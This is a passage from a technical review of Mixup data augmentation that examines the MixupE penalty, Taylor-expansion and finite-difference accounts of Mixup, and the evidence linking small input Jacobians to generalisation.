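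The paper cites two results in support of this analysis. Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.2 and was lower at λ = 0.5, which the paper attributes to a penalty that grows with λ². The gain over AdAutoMix, an earlier mixing method, was 2.40% on corrupted images and 1.19% on clean ones. Both results could occur without a derivative penalty, because almost any augmentation hurts accuracy when it is strong enough, and training on disturbed images should help most on disturbed images whether or not a second-order expansion describes the training well.

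## The all-orders analysis and the MixupE penalty

The second-order formulas do not show how much the higher-order terms add to Mixup's loss. Zou and colleagues extend the expansion around the training points to any order K, then use its first-order term to design an extra penalty called MixupE, for "Mixup Enhanced".

### Theorem 1

The all-orders analysis starts from the exact rewriting of the mixup loss used by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, in which the label stays y while the input moves from x to x + av, where v = r − x and r is a random training input. It then applies two Taylor expansions, one inside the other.

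The inner expansion describes the network. Let Dᵏ be the directional derivative of order k at x along v. Between x and the blend, the logits change by aΔ, where

Δ = D¹ + (a/2!) D² + … + (aᴷ⁻¹/K!) Dᴷ + aᴷ⁻¹ψ₁(a)

The outer expansion describes the loss, which has the form h(f) − y·f. For cross-entropy, h is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and its first derivative is the vector of probabilities p. Expanding h around f(x) gives Theorem 1: the Mixup loss equals the ERM loss plus the average, over the training examples, a and r, of

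a(p − y)·Δ + Σ from k = 2 to K of (aᵏ/k!) h⁽ᵏ⁾(Δ) + aᴷψ₂(a)

Here h⁽ᵏ⁾(Δ) is the k-th directional derivative of h along Δ, evaluated at the logits f(x). The first part is the prediction error multiplied by the change in the logits, the middle sum comes from the curvature of the loss, and the last part is the remainder. Both ψ₁ and ψ₂ go to zero as a does.

Collecting powers of a makes this easier to read. The contribution of order k is E[aᵏ]/k! times the k-th derivative of the loss along the line from x to r. Stopping at K = 2 gives R₁, R₂ and R₃ again. For a single logit, the third derivative of the loss is

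h‴(D¹)³ + 3h″D¹D² + (p − y)D³

The network's third derivative appears only once, multiplied by the error, so its term can have either sign. The same holds at every order. A squared Dᵏ, which would penalise the derivative's size as a norm does, first appears at order 2k. The squared second derivative therefore first appears at order 4, with coefficient p(1 − p)/120 when α = 1, compared with p(1 − p)/12 for the squared first derivative. Mixup's loss contains directional derivatives of every order, but most of these terms are not penalties in the usual sense.

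The theorem requires f to be K times differentiable at the training points. In a talk on the paper, Zou and colleagues require at least two continuous derivatives, which again rules out ReLU networks.

The MixupE paper concludes that no explicit regulariser can replace Mixup, because such a regulariser would need infinitely many derivatives. But its theorem covers only finite K and does not guarantee that the remainder at a given a shrinks as K grows.

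### How much each order contributes

At α = 1, the average of aᵏ is 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing by k! gives coefficients of 1/3, 1/12, 1/60 and 1/360 for the first four orders. In the talk, Zou and colleagues describe the first order as dominant. The coefficients alone are not enough to show this, because the derivatives grow with the distance between the examples, and higher-order ones grow faster.

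The two-point example, with x = 1 labelled 1, x = −1 labelled 0 and a network f(x) = wx, allows a direct check.

| Slope w | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Exact increase over the ERM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.458 |

The first-order term accounts for 86% of the increase at slope 0.5, 41% at slope 2 and less than 0.1% at slope 10. Moving the points apart has the same effect as increasing the slope, so the last row also applies to slope 2 with the points at ±5. First-order dominance is therefore plausible for a network whose logits barely change between examples, as happens early in training, but not for one that separates the classes confidently.

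Adding more orders doesn't necessarily help. At slope 10, the first ten orders add up to 2.1, more than four times the true increase. The Taylor series of the logistic loss converges only within a limited distance, and above a slope of about 1.8 the far end of the line is beyond that distance. Even at slope 2, where the first three orders add up to 0.192, the terms eventually grow without limit. Zou and colleagues are right that a second-order formula cannot substitute for Mixup here, but the infinite series cannot substitute for it either.

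A linear network isolates the outer expansion, since all its directional derivatives beyond the first are zero. The talk includes an experiment with a linear logistic classifier on separable data, where a flat boundary can split the classes perfectly. The loss kept falling as the weights grew under both ERM and Mixup, and Zou and colleagues conclude that Mixup's implicit bias vanishes for linear models. But the two-point data are also separable, and their exact Mixup loss is lowest at a slope of about 3.5, so growth under Mixup must eventually stop there.

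*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) contains a counterexample with noisy labels. The inputs are again ±1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. ERM fits these frequencies exactly with a slope of log 3, or about 1.10. Between the two points, Mixup's average label follows a straight line, but the fitted probability follows an S-shaped curve that lies farther from one half than the line does. Minimising the Mixup loss therefore gives a smaller slope.

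### The sign problem

Zou and colleagues write the first-order term as E[a] times the average over the training examples of

q(x) = (p − y)ᵀJ(x)(x̄ − x)

where x̄ is the mean training input. They split q into one part per class:

q(x) = Σₖ cₖ ‖∇fₖ(x)‖ ‖x̄ − x‖

The factor cₖ is pₖ − yₖ times the cosine of the angle between ∇fₖ and x̄ − x. A smaller gradient lowers the loss when cₖ is positive, as one would want from a penalty, but a larger gradient lowers it when cₖ is negative.

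To test whether this happens in practice, they trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with Mixup and tracked the smallest cₖ over all images and classes. It was negative early in training. But with 50,000 training images and ten classes, this is the smallest of 500,000 values, and one negative value is enough to make it negative. The measurement therefore does not show that the first-order term as a whole rewards larger derivatives.

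Training also does not necessarily increase the input derivatives when doing so would lower the first-order term. At slope −2 in the two-point example, the network misclassifies both points. A more negative slope would lower the first-order term, whose derivative with respect to the slope is 0.36, but it would raise the ERM loss by more, because that loss has derivative −0.88.

A positive cₖ does not guarantee a useful penalty either, because cₖ itself depends on the network. In the example, q is the slope times the probability of the wrong class. It grows until the slope reaches about 1.28 and then falls, because the probability shrinks faster than the slope rises. At slope 2, q is 0.238, and a steeper network would have a smaller q.

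### The penalty and its substitute

MixupE keeps the Mixup loss and adds η times

R = E[a] × the average of |q(x)|

The absolute value means that a negative q adds to the loss instead of reducing it. Computing q exactly would require differentiating the network with respect to its input at every step, so Zou and colleagues replace it with

q̂(x) = (y − p)·f(x)

The substitute q̂ equals q if the inputs have mean zero and f(x) = J(x)x, which holds for ReLU networks without biases. With f(x) = 2x in the two-point example, both are 0.238 at x = 1. With f(x) = 2x + 1, q is 0.095 and q̂ is 0.142 at x = 1, while at x = −1 they are 0.538 and 0.269. A single bias can therefore make the substitute too large for one example and too small for another. The residual networks in the experiments use batch normalisation, which contributes large bias-like terms, as Srinivas and Fleuret observed. The vision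 Transformer uses smooth activations and layer normalisation, so the ReLU argument doesn't apply to it.

What q̂ penalises becomes clearer after a little algebra. Since log pⱼ equals zⱼ minus the same constant for every class, the substitute can be rewritten as

q̂(x) = H(p) − ℓ

where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the unmixed example. At slope 2 this is 0.365 − 0.127 = 0.238. The penalty is thus on the gap between how uncertain the network is and how large its loss turns out to be. Like R₁ in a ReLU network without biases, it does not depend on how steep the network is around the training inputs.

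On a confidently misclassified example, the loss exceeds the entropy, and the penalty pushes the network to be less confident in the wrong class. On correctly classified examples, the effect depends on confidence. With ten classes and equal logits for the nine wrong ones, the penalty rises with the probability of the correct class up to about 0.48 and then falls, so it pushes that probability down when it is below 0.48 and up when it is above. With two classes, the turning point is at about 0.78, which corresponds to the slope of 1.28 from before. Taking the absolute value deals with negative values of q, but the penalty still favours steeper networks once they classify the examples well.

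### The algorithm

One training step works as follows:

1. Blend two batches and compute the Mixup loss L.
2. Run the first batch through the network again without blending, and compute q̂ for each example.
3. Average |q̂| over the batch and multiply by α/(2α + 1), the mean of a. This gives R.
4. Multiply L + ηR by κ = L/(L + ηR) and update the weights.

Zou and colleagues include κ so that no improvement can come merely from a larger loss. If κ is differentiated along with the rest of step 4, however, the penalty has no effect, because κ(L + ηR) equals L, whose gradient is the ordinary Mixup gradient. The method works only if the software treats κ as a constant during differentiation, which gives the gradient κ(∇L + η∇R). The paper specifies this, and *Supplementary Material for MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2023) includes a code listing that implements it by computing κ from copies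 of the loss that carry no gradient.

Step 2 needs another forward pass because Mixup computes f only at the blends. The paper calls this extra computation negligible on the grounds that training has already computed f(x). On ImageNet, Zou and colleagues processed blended and unblended images together, which made MixupE 1.3 times slower than Mixup.

MixupE uses small values of η. For the smaller image datasets, the values tried ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the value used was mostly 0.001. The Mixup loss already contains q with weight E[a]. Where q̂ equals q, MixupE raises that weight to (1 + η)E[a] for a positive q and lowers it to (1 − η)E[a] for a negative one. At η = 0.001, this changes the weight by 0.1%. A negative q still lowers the total loss, and would until η reached 1. At the strengths used for images, the penalty therefore barely changes the sign problem.

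### The generalisation bound

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns generalised linear models, whose score is θᵀx. It shows that if |q̂| never exceeds γ, the gap between the expected and training loss is at most a term proportional to γ/√n plus a term that does not depend on the penalty. The proof requires that limiting |q̂| also limits the weights.

The two-point example contradicts that step. For every positive slope, |q̂| is below 0.28, so setting γ to 0.28 allows slopes of any size, whereas the preprint's proof would limit them to 0.14. The proof mistakenly uses an upper bound on |y − p| where it needs a lower one. No useful lower bound exists, because |y − p| approaches zero for confident, correct predictions.

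Zou and colleagues give a different proof in the published supplement, where they assume that the label is a linear function of the input, with weights that are a rescaled copy of the model's. Fixed class labels of 0 and 1 don't satisfy this assumption, so neither proof supports the bound for an ordinary classifier.

### Results

The largest set of experiments covers image classification, with five runs per setting on the smaller datasets. Test errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were as follows.

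| Dataset and network | ERM | Mixup | MixupE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet50 | 4.71% | 4.53% | 3.53% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet101 | 4.21% | 4.43% | 3.35% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 4.24% | 3.03% | 2.94% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet50 | 24.68% | 23.03% | 20.23% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet101 | 23.20% | 23.05% | 18.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 22.20% | 19.38% | 17.12% |

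On ImageNet, MixupE was more accurate than Mixup by 0.5 percentage points for a ResNet-50, 0.7 for a vision Transformer and 0.8 for CoAtNet-0, which combines convolution with attention. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3 points. On recordings of short spoken commands, the error of a VGG-11 network fell from 4.63% with Mixup to 3.93% with MixupE, but a smaller LeNet improved by only 0.1 points.

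The gains on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, were far larger. PreActResNet18 reached 54.97% accuracy with ERM, 54.64% with Mixup and 62.21% with MixupE, and PreActResNet50 gained more than 12 points over Mixup. But the baselines were weak. *Region Mixup* (2024) reports 65.45% for plain Mixup with PreActResNet18, above MixupE's result. That experiment used 400 epochs instead of 200 and a stronger weight decay. In *TransformMix* (2024), a ResNet-18 reached 61.68% without mixing and 63.86% with Mixup. Better-tuned training might therefore have achieved much of the Tiny-ImageNet gain without the penalty.

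On the 15 tabular datasets, MixupE had the lowest average error on nine, Mixup on five and ERM on one, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. MixupE came first on five of the six graph datasets, but the procedure favoured it. Zou and colleagues chose the training epoch and the settings by test accuracy, and they searched 45 combinations of α and η for MixupE but only nine values of α for Mixup. *Is Graph Mixup Beneficial?*, an independent evaluation of graph versions of Mixup by Forbat and Gemulla, found no significant gains over the baseline.

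The talk adds a test on deformed CIFAR-100 images, with networks trained only on normal ones. MixupE was more accurate than Mixup on six of the eight deformations. Under rotations of up to 20 degrees, for example, its accuracy was 62.23%, compared with 56.48% for Mixup. It was less accurate on the other two, which shrank the image, with 36.58% to Mixup's 42.02% in the more extreme case.

### What the ablation isolates

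Zou and colleagues also added the penalty to ERM, using PreActResNet50 on CIFAR-100. The error was 24.68% with ERM, 23.03% with Mixup, 22.42% with ERM plus the penalty and 20.23% with MixupE. The penalty lowered the error both with and without Mixup, and ERM plus the penalty did slightly better than Mixup alone.

The MixupE paper attributes MixupE's advantage over ERM plus the penalty to Mixup's higher-order terms. The comparison shows only that Mixup contributes something the penalty lacks. At α = 1, Mixup also contains the first-order term, at a thousand times the penalty's usual weight. It also includes second-order terms and softens the labels, which Carratino and colleagues treat as a separate effect. Isolating the effect of the higher-order terms would require changing them while holding the first- and second-order terms and the label softening fixed.

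It is also uncertain how much the penalty contributes. With η set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the CIFAR-100 error was 20.23%, 20.84%, 21.01% and 20.87%. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is not overly sensitive to η. But the weakest penalty removes 2.8 points of error and one a thousand times stronger does no better, so the gain may come from some other part of the procedure.

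The additional forward pass may explain part of MixupE's improvement. In training mode, batch normalisation keeps running averages for use at test time. Under Mixup these averages come from blended images, while in MixupE's code listing half of the passes use ordinary images, like those in the test set. This would help at any value of η. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the penalty also improved ERM, which already trains on ordinary images, and the vision Transformer, which has no batch normalisation.

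Another missing control is Mixup with an ordinary loss on the unmixed examples, which is what the existing method RegMixup uses. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) reports accuracies of 78.85% for RegMixup and 77.50% for Mixup on CIFAR-100, and 69.76% and 67.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Since q̂ contains the loss on the unmixed example, some of MixupE's benefit could come from that loss, although its small coefficient makes a large contribution hard to explain.

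Reproducing the published figures may not be straightforward. The example CIFAR-100 command in the released code, as mirrored by the software index ecosyste.ms, trains for 800 epochs with α = 2, whereas the paper specifies 200 epochs and α = 1. When the mirror was last updated in November 2024, the repository had not changed since the day of its release in August 2023. There appears to be no independent replication, and later comparisons do not always include the method. For example, *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (2024), which trains on several blends of each pair at once, compares its method with seven other augmentation methods but not with MixupE.

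## Does Mixup really act as a derivative penalty?

MixupE's ablation doesn't show how much of Mixup's benefit comes from derivative terms. To test the derivative account more directly, some researchers measured the derivatives of networks trained with Mixup, and others trained networks on an approximate loss to see whether they behaved like Mixup networks.

### Measured derivatives and approximate losses

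Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, one with ERM and one with Mixup, and evaluated both at the same points between random pairs of training images. The Mixup network had smaller input gradients at these points. It also made fewer "misses", predictions of a class that neither image belongs to.

The gradient result is hard to interpret because a caption labels the quantity the gradient of the model, while the discussion treats it as evidence about the gradient of the loss, and the two can move in opposite directions. If it is the gradient of the logits, softer labels alone might explain the result, because they lead to smaller logits with smaller derivatives. But rescaling the logits can't reduce the number of misses, so Mixup does change the shape of the function between training images.

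Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their second-order formula on the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network twice each, once on the exact Mixup loss and once on ERM plus R₁, R₂ and R₃. The training and test losses of the two versions stayed close throughout. However, they evaluated each version with its own loss, so they never compared the two formulas on the same network.

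The test also suits the approximation because the formula is most accurate at moderate weights, and the logistic regression's weights cannot grow without limit when no straight line separates the crescents. The ReLU network can separate them, so the agreement between its Mixup loss and the approximate loss cannot last indefinitely. The approximate loss can fall towards zero, as it does in the two-point example. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* that with C equally common classes and α = 1, no network can bring the Mixup loss below (C − 1)/(2C), which is 0.25 for two classes.

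In the most demanding test, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using their approximate loss without its second-derivative term. They repeated the training ten times. Training loss, test loss and test accuracy followed those of ordinary Mixup, and the approximation also reproduced Mixup's less confident predictions. They found similar behaviour with a logistic regression on 1,000 random features, using 30 versions of the two-moons dataset with a fifth of the training labels flipped.

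This is good evidence for Carratino and colleagues' approximation as a whole, which includes the shrunken inputs and softened labels as well as the derivative terms. To separate these effects, they trained a third network with the shrunken inputs and softened labels but without the derivative terms. They then computed the derivative terms for all three kinds of network and found smaller values for Mixup than for ERM or the third network.

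These values depend on confidence as well as on derivatives. The penalty on the distance from the target Jacobian involves dividing by p(1 − p), which is tiny for a confident network. In the two-point example, this penalty rises from 0.065 at a slope of 3.5, where the Mixup loss is lowest, to 23 at a slope of 10, while its squared-slope part falls from 0.040 to 0.003. An ERM network could therefore score worse than a Mixup network just because it is more confident. The comparison with the third network is fairer because that network also learned from softened labels. It suggests that Mixup reduces these terms more than label softening alone does. But Carratino and colleagues used the third network only to measure the terms, not to compare accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reduction helps on new data.

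### Steps too long for a Taylor expansion

Mixup's steps are often too long for a Taylor expansion around x to be accurate, and in a ReLU network adding higher-order terms does not help. For example, if f(x) = max(0, x) and we mix x = 1 with −1, giving −1 weight a, the blended input is 1 − 2a. The function has slope 1 and no curvature at x = 1, so an expansion of first or higher order gives an output of 1 − 2a. This is correct up to a = ½, but at a = 0.75 the expansion gives −0.5, while the true output is 0.

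A network's Mixup loss can change even if its derivatives at the training points don't. In the two-point example, the network f(x) = 2x has an exact Mixup loss of 0.320. Three extra ReLU units can add a tent-shaped bump to its logit between −½ and ½, with a height of 5 at zero. The new network has the same outputs and derivatives of every order as the original at the training points, ±1, and at ±0.75, where Carratino and colleagues centre their expansion. Any expansion around these points therefore gives both networks the same loss, but the bump raises the exact Mixup loss to 0.497.

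With a smooth activation such as Softplus, the derivatives of all orders at one point in principle determine the whole function. But any finite number of them does not determine its values elsewhere, and the infinite Taylor series can diverge, as in the two-point example.

In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1024, a setting at which almost no blend is close to a training image. λ averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.011, so practically every blend is the midpoint of two images, and on average only one blend per epoch pairs an image with itself. After 50 epochs, the network's accuracy on the original training images was still within one percentage point of ERM's.

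Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that the midpoints of six or more points drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely determine the points. This makes the result possible but does not explain how the network finds the right labels so quickly. The behaviour of the loss close to each training image can't explain this either, because training hardly ever evaluates the loss there.

### Differences along segments

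The best reply to these objections is that Mixup controls finite differences, the changes in the network's output over the whole segment between two examples. These are well defined for ReLU networks. The change in output from x to the blend x + av is the integral of the first directional derivative along the path, even if the path crosses kinks.

Squared error gives the clearest version of this argument. Suppose the network already fits the labels of x and x′ exactly. The blended label then lies on the chord, the straight line from f(x) to f(x′), and the loss at the blend is half the squared gap between the network and the chord. If the second directional derivative along the segment has the constant value D², the gap is

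a(1 − a)D²/2

and averaging the loss over a uniform λ gives (D²)²/240. Under these conditions Mixup really is a penalty on squared curvature, measured over the full distance between two examples. It also detects kinks. For max(0, x), the chord from 1 to −1 has height ½ at the midpoint, where the function is 0, so the gap is ½ even though the second derivative is zero at both ends.

This preserves part of the derivative account but changes what is penalised. Mixup penalises bending between examples, but not a straight line, however steep. It also penalises bending when the true function bends in the same way. If the correct label is x², mixing 1 and −1 in equal parts gives the input 0 the label 1, when its correct label is 0.

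For classification with cross-entropy, the chord describes the probabilities rather than the logits. Between two isolated examples of opposite classes, the ideal probability of the first class is 1 − a, so the ideal logit is log((1 − a)/a). The size of its slope in a is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is 4 at the midpoint, 11 at a = 0.1 and 101 at a = 0.01. A network that fitted the Mixup loss perfectly would therefore have its steepest logits beside the training points, which is where an explicit Jacobian penalty would penalise steep slopes.

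In a more extreme example from Chidambaram and colleagues, two points of class 1 lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two points of class 2 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Just above the origin, the only blends are between the two class 1 points, so the ideal probability of class 1 is 1. Just to the right of it, the only blends are between the two class 2 points, so that probability is 0. The ideal Mixup classifier therefore jumps at the origin and has no derivative there. A real network can't reproduce the jump, but it lowers its loss by being as steep there as it can.

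Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, measured the gap from the chord in four networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 without Mixup. They compared each network's prediction for a blend of two images with the same blend of its predictions for the original images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

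| Network | Average divergence over λ | Peak divergence, at λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.72 | 3.10 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 2.02 | 3.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.26 | 4.05 |
| ResNet152V2 | 2.61 | 4.68 |

These are large departures from linearity. For a midpoint between two confidently classified images of different classes, a divergence of 3.65 could mean that the network gives one of their classes nearly all the probability and the other about 0.0002, or that it gives each of them 0.013 and the rest to other classes.

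Medina and colleagues also trained smaller "student" networks to imitate these "teachers" on blended images, and concluded that the students became more linear between training images than their teachers. This is only indirect evidence about Mixup because, on CIFAR, the students learned only from the teachers' outputs, without blended labels, and had a different architecture.

### When Mixup gets the training points wrong

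Chidambaram and colleagues show that the ideal Mixup prediction at a point is the average label of the blends near it. At a training point, this average can differ from the point's own label. Their simplest example has three training points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. Mixing 0 and 2 in nearly equal parts produces inputs close to 1 with the outer points' label.

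They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on these points. The network gave the middle point a probability of belonging to the wrong class of 0.156 with α = 1, 0.603 with α = 32 and 0.650 with α = 128, so it misclassified the point at the two higher values. At high α, nearly all blends close to 1 come from pairing 0 with 2, which accounts for two of the nine ordered pairs, or from pairing 1 with itself, which accounts for one. The ideal probability of the wrong class therefore approaches two thirds for a network that cannot change abruptly around the middle point.

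A derivative penalty strong enough to cause this error would normally flatten the function everywhere, pulling the outputs at 0 and 2 towards two thirds as well. The Mixup network instead gave probabilities of at least 0.997 at both outer points at α = 32. Its error came from a conflict between labels at the middle point, which the derivatives at 0 and 2 do not reflect.

Mixup can fail to fit the training data even without a large α. At α = 1, it failed on a dataset of ten points in a row with alternating classes, although ERM did not fit that dataset completely either.

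Chidambaram and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this failure. If no training point lies on a segment between another training point and a point of a different class, the ideal Mixup classifier assigns every training point to its own class with certainty and is continuous there. Image datasets seem to meet this condition. In a random fifth of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no sampled blend came close to an image of a third class. This is consistent with the near-perfect training accuracy at α = 1024.

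At the other extreme, Mixup makes no difference to the predictions of some models. Carratino and colleagues proved this for linear least-squares regression, and Chidambaram and colleagues showed it for linear classifiers on high-dimensional data. If n training points come from a standard Gaussian distribution in more than 10n ln n + n − 1 dimensions (about 4,700 for 100 points), then with probability at least 1 − 2/n, the Mixup solution points in the same direction as the one that ERM reaches by gradient descent. The two weight vectors can still differ in length. A linear model's input derivatives are its weights, so Mixup can limit their size here, but this changes only the model's confidence and not its accuracy.

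### Training for too long

Liu and colleagues found that training with Mixup for longer can reduce test accuracy even as the Mixup loss continues to fall. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without other data augmentation for up to 1,600 epochs. The Mixup loss fell throughout, but test accuracy began to decline after about 200 epochs. Test accuracy did not decline in this way under ERM. A ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. If Mixup helped because its loss contains useful penalties, one might expect further minimisation of that loss to preserve the benefit.

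Smaller training sets made the decline start earlier, while random cropping and flipping delayed it. With these augmentations and a tenth of the training images, the decline still appeared on both datasets in runs of up to 7,000 epochs.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong labels. Mixup labels each blend by interpolating linearly between the labels of its two examples, so some labels are wrong unless the true label probabilities also vary linearly between examples. Networks tend to learn the consistent pattern in their data first and fit the errors later. In a regression problem where a second network supplied the true labels, test loss under Mixup fell and then rose, while under ERM it levelled off. Fixing λ at one half, where the labels are least accurate, made the rise start earlier. Mixup still did better than ERM on this problem.

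On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, switching from Mixup to ERM partway through training prevented the decline if the switch did not come too late. Switching too early could lose the benefit of Mixup. Mixup therefore seems to help mostly early in training, which makes the minimum of its loss a poor guide to why it works in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that the gradient with respect to the weights grows during Mixup training instead of vanishing, so the networks people use have probably not reached a minimum. The same caution applies to Chidambaram and colleagues' ideal classifier. The switching results do not refute the derivative account, because Liu and colleagues did not track the derivative terms, and a network can also overfit under an explicit penalty.

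### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is label smoothing, since Mixup also softens the labels. In the original Mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues compared Mixup with several of its ingredients, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the median test error over the last ten epochs at two strengths of weight decay. Where they tried several strengths of smoothing or noise, the table shows the one with the lowest error.

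| Training | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Label smoothing | 5.25% | 5.02% |
| Gaussian noise on the inputs | 5.53% | 5.04% |
| Blended inputs, label of the nearer image | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Blended inputs with label smoothing | 4.98% | 5.06% |
| Mixup among the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |

A median over epochs does not show how much the results vary between training runs, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little. With the better weight decay for each method, Mixup lowers the error by 0.94 points and label smoothing by 0.16. Blending the inputs and smoothing the labels independently of the blend lowers it by 0.20 points. Most of Mixup's gain therefore requires labels that change with the position of the blend, as expected under the chord account.

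Two other rows bear on the derivative account. Gaussian noise, whose loss contains a Jacobian penalty to second order, gained only 0.14 points at best and did harm at higher strengths. Mixing only among near neighbours shortens the steps, which should make a Taylor expansion more accurate, but it also removed most of the gain. That comparison is confounded, because shorter steps also make the derivative terms smaller, and near neighbours are more likely to share a class.

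Another explanation concerns margins, the distances between the examples and the decision boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues consider the line segments that join pairs of examples. They prove that the ideal Mixup classifier assigns a point to class i if every segment through the point joins class i to another class and the point is always nearer the class i end. Such points can lie up to halfway from class i to the nearest other class. Mixup therefore tends to place the boundary midway between the classes.

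They tested this on a version of the two-moons data with a wide gap between the crescents, training two-layer networks for 1,500 epochs and averaging ten runs. ERM produced a nearly straight boundary that depended almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Mixup, with both α = 1 and α = 1024, produced a boundary that used both coordinates and curved with the crescents. The result also bears on feature learning, which concerns the properties of the input a network learns to use. When the gap was narrower, ERM also learned more of the curve, so Mixup's advantage depends on the data allowing an easy shortcut.

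The margin account is compatible with the finite-difference account. If a network's output has to change gradually from one class to the other, it needs room on both sides of the boundary, which favours a boundary in the middle of the gap. Both accounts concern the function between examples, whereas the Taylor expansion concerns the function's derivatives at the examples.

Oh and Yun (2023) offer a statistical explanation in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*. For a family of two-class problems with linear classifiers, they prove that the number of examples ordinary training needs to find the best boundary grows exponentially with the separation between the classes, and that Mixup needs far fewer. When the classes are far apart, ordinary training depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, while Mixup creates blends in the gap from every pair of opposite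 examples. This fits with Chidambaram and colleagues' result for high-dimensional linear classifiers. In their setting all the training points are equally close to the boundary, so ordinary training already uses all of them and Mixup gives no advantage.

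## What derivative penalties do to accuracy on new data

Even if Mixup penalises derivatives, this explains its gains only if making derivatives smaller improves accuracy on new data. Networks with small Jacobians could tend to generalise better even if shrinking the Jacobian did not help, because some other feature of training may both shrink the Jacobian and raise accuracy.

### Networks that already have small Jacobians

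Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on four image datasets and compared those that fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. Their largest experiment varied the width from 1 to 65,536 units and the depth from 2 to 65 layers, along with the activation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. 2,160 networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Among these, networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a lower test error, and the same was true on the other datasets. The paper shows this in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how strong the relationship is.

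Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Both the gap and the Jacobian norm were smaller with correct labels instead of random ones, with data augmentation, with ReLU instead of an activation that levels off, and with small batches instead of the full dataset. But the norm can't have caused the gap with random labels. They contain no information about the test labels, so a network trained on them would do no better than chance however small its Jacobian was.

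They measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which shrinks as the network becomes confident. A large average norm may therefore mean only that the network is unsure about many test images, and such a network will get many of them wrong. The norm of the logit Jacobian, which Hoffman and colleagues penalise, predicted test accuracy less well. The individual images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, as expected when a network is confidently wrong.

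The norm of the input derivatives also depends on where it is measured. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST, it dropped sharply near the training images along an ellipse that passed through three of them, but stayed roughly level along random ellipses. A network can therefore be much less sensitive to input changes near the data than elsewhere.

### Does ordinary training already lower the Jacobian?

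Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use the logit Jacobian instead. They call its mean squared Frobenius norm over the training set the network's geometric complexity. Hoffman and colleagues add the same quantity, up to a coefficient, to the loss as a penalty. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, penalties on the spectral norms of the weight matrices and stronger weight decay both lowered the geometric complexity. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also lowered it, and they raised test accuracy even though all the networks reached a training loss of zero.

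Dherin and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from one small batch at a time, itself favours a small Jacobian. The argument has three steps:

1. Gradient descent takes steps of a finite size h. The resulting path is closer to steepest descent on L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² than on the batch loss L itself, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. The steps therefore act as a penalty on that gradient.
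2. For cross-entropy, ∇L is a sum over examples and classes of the error pⱼ − yⱼ times the weight gradient of logit j. Squaring it gives the squared weight gradients of the logits, weighted by the squared errors, plus cross terms. If the cross terms are small or positive, training favours logits with small weight gradients. This effect is proportional to h/B, where B is the batch size.
3. A small change in a layer's input has the same effect on its output as some small change in its weights. This gives an upper bound on the squared norm of the Jacobian, which is the squared norm of the logits' weight gradient divided by a quantity T that depends on the weights and the layers' outputs.

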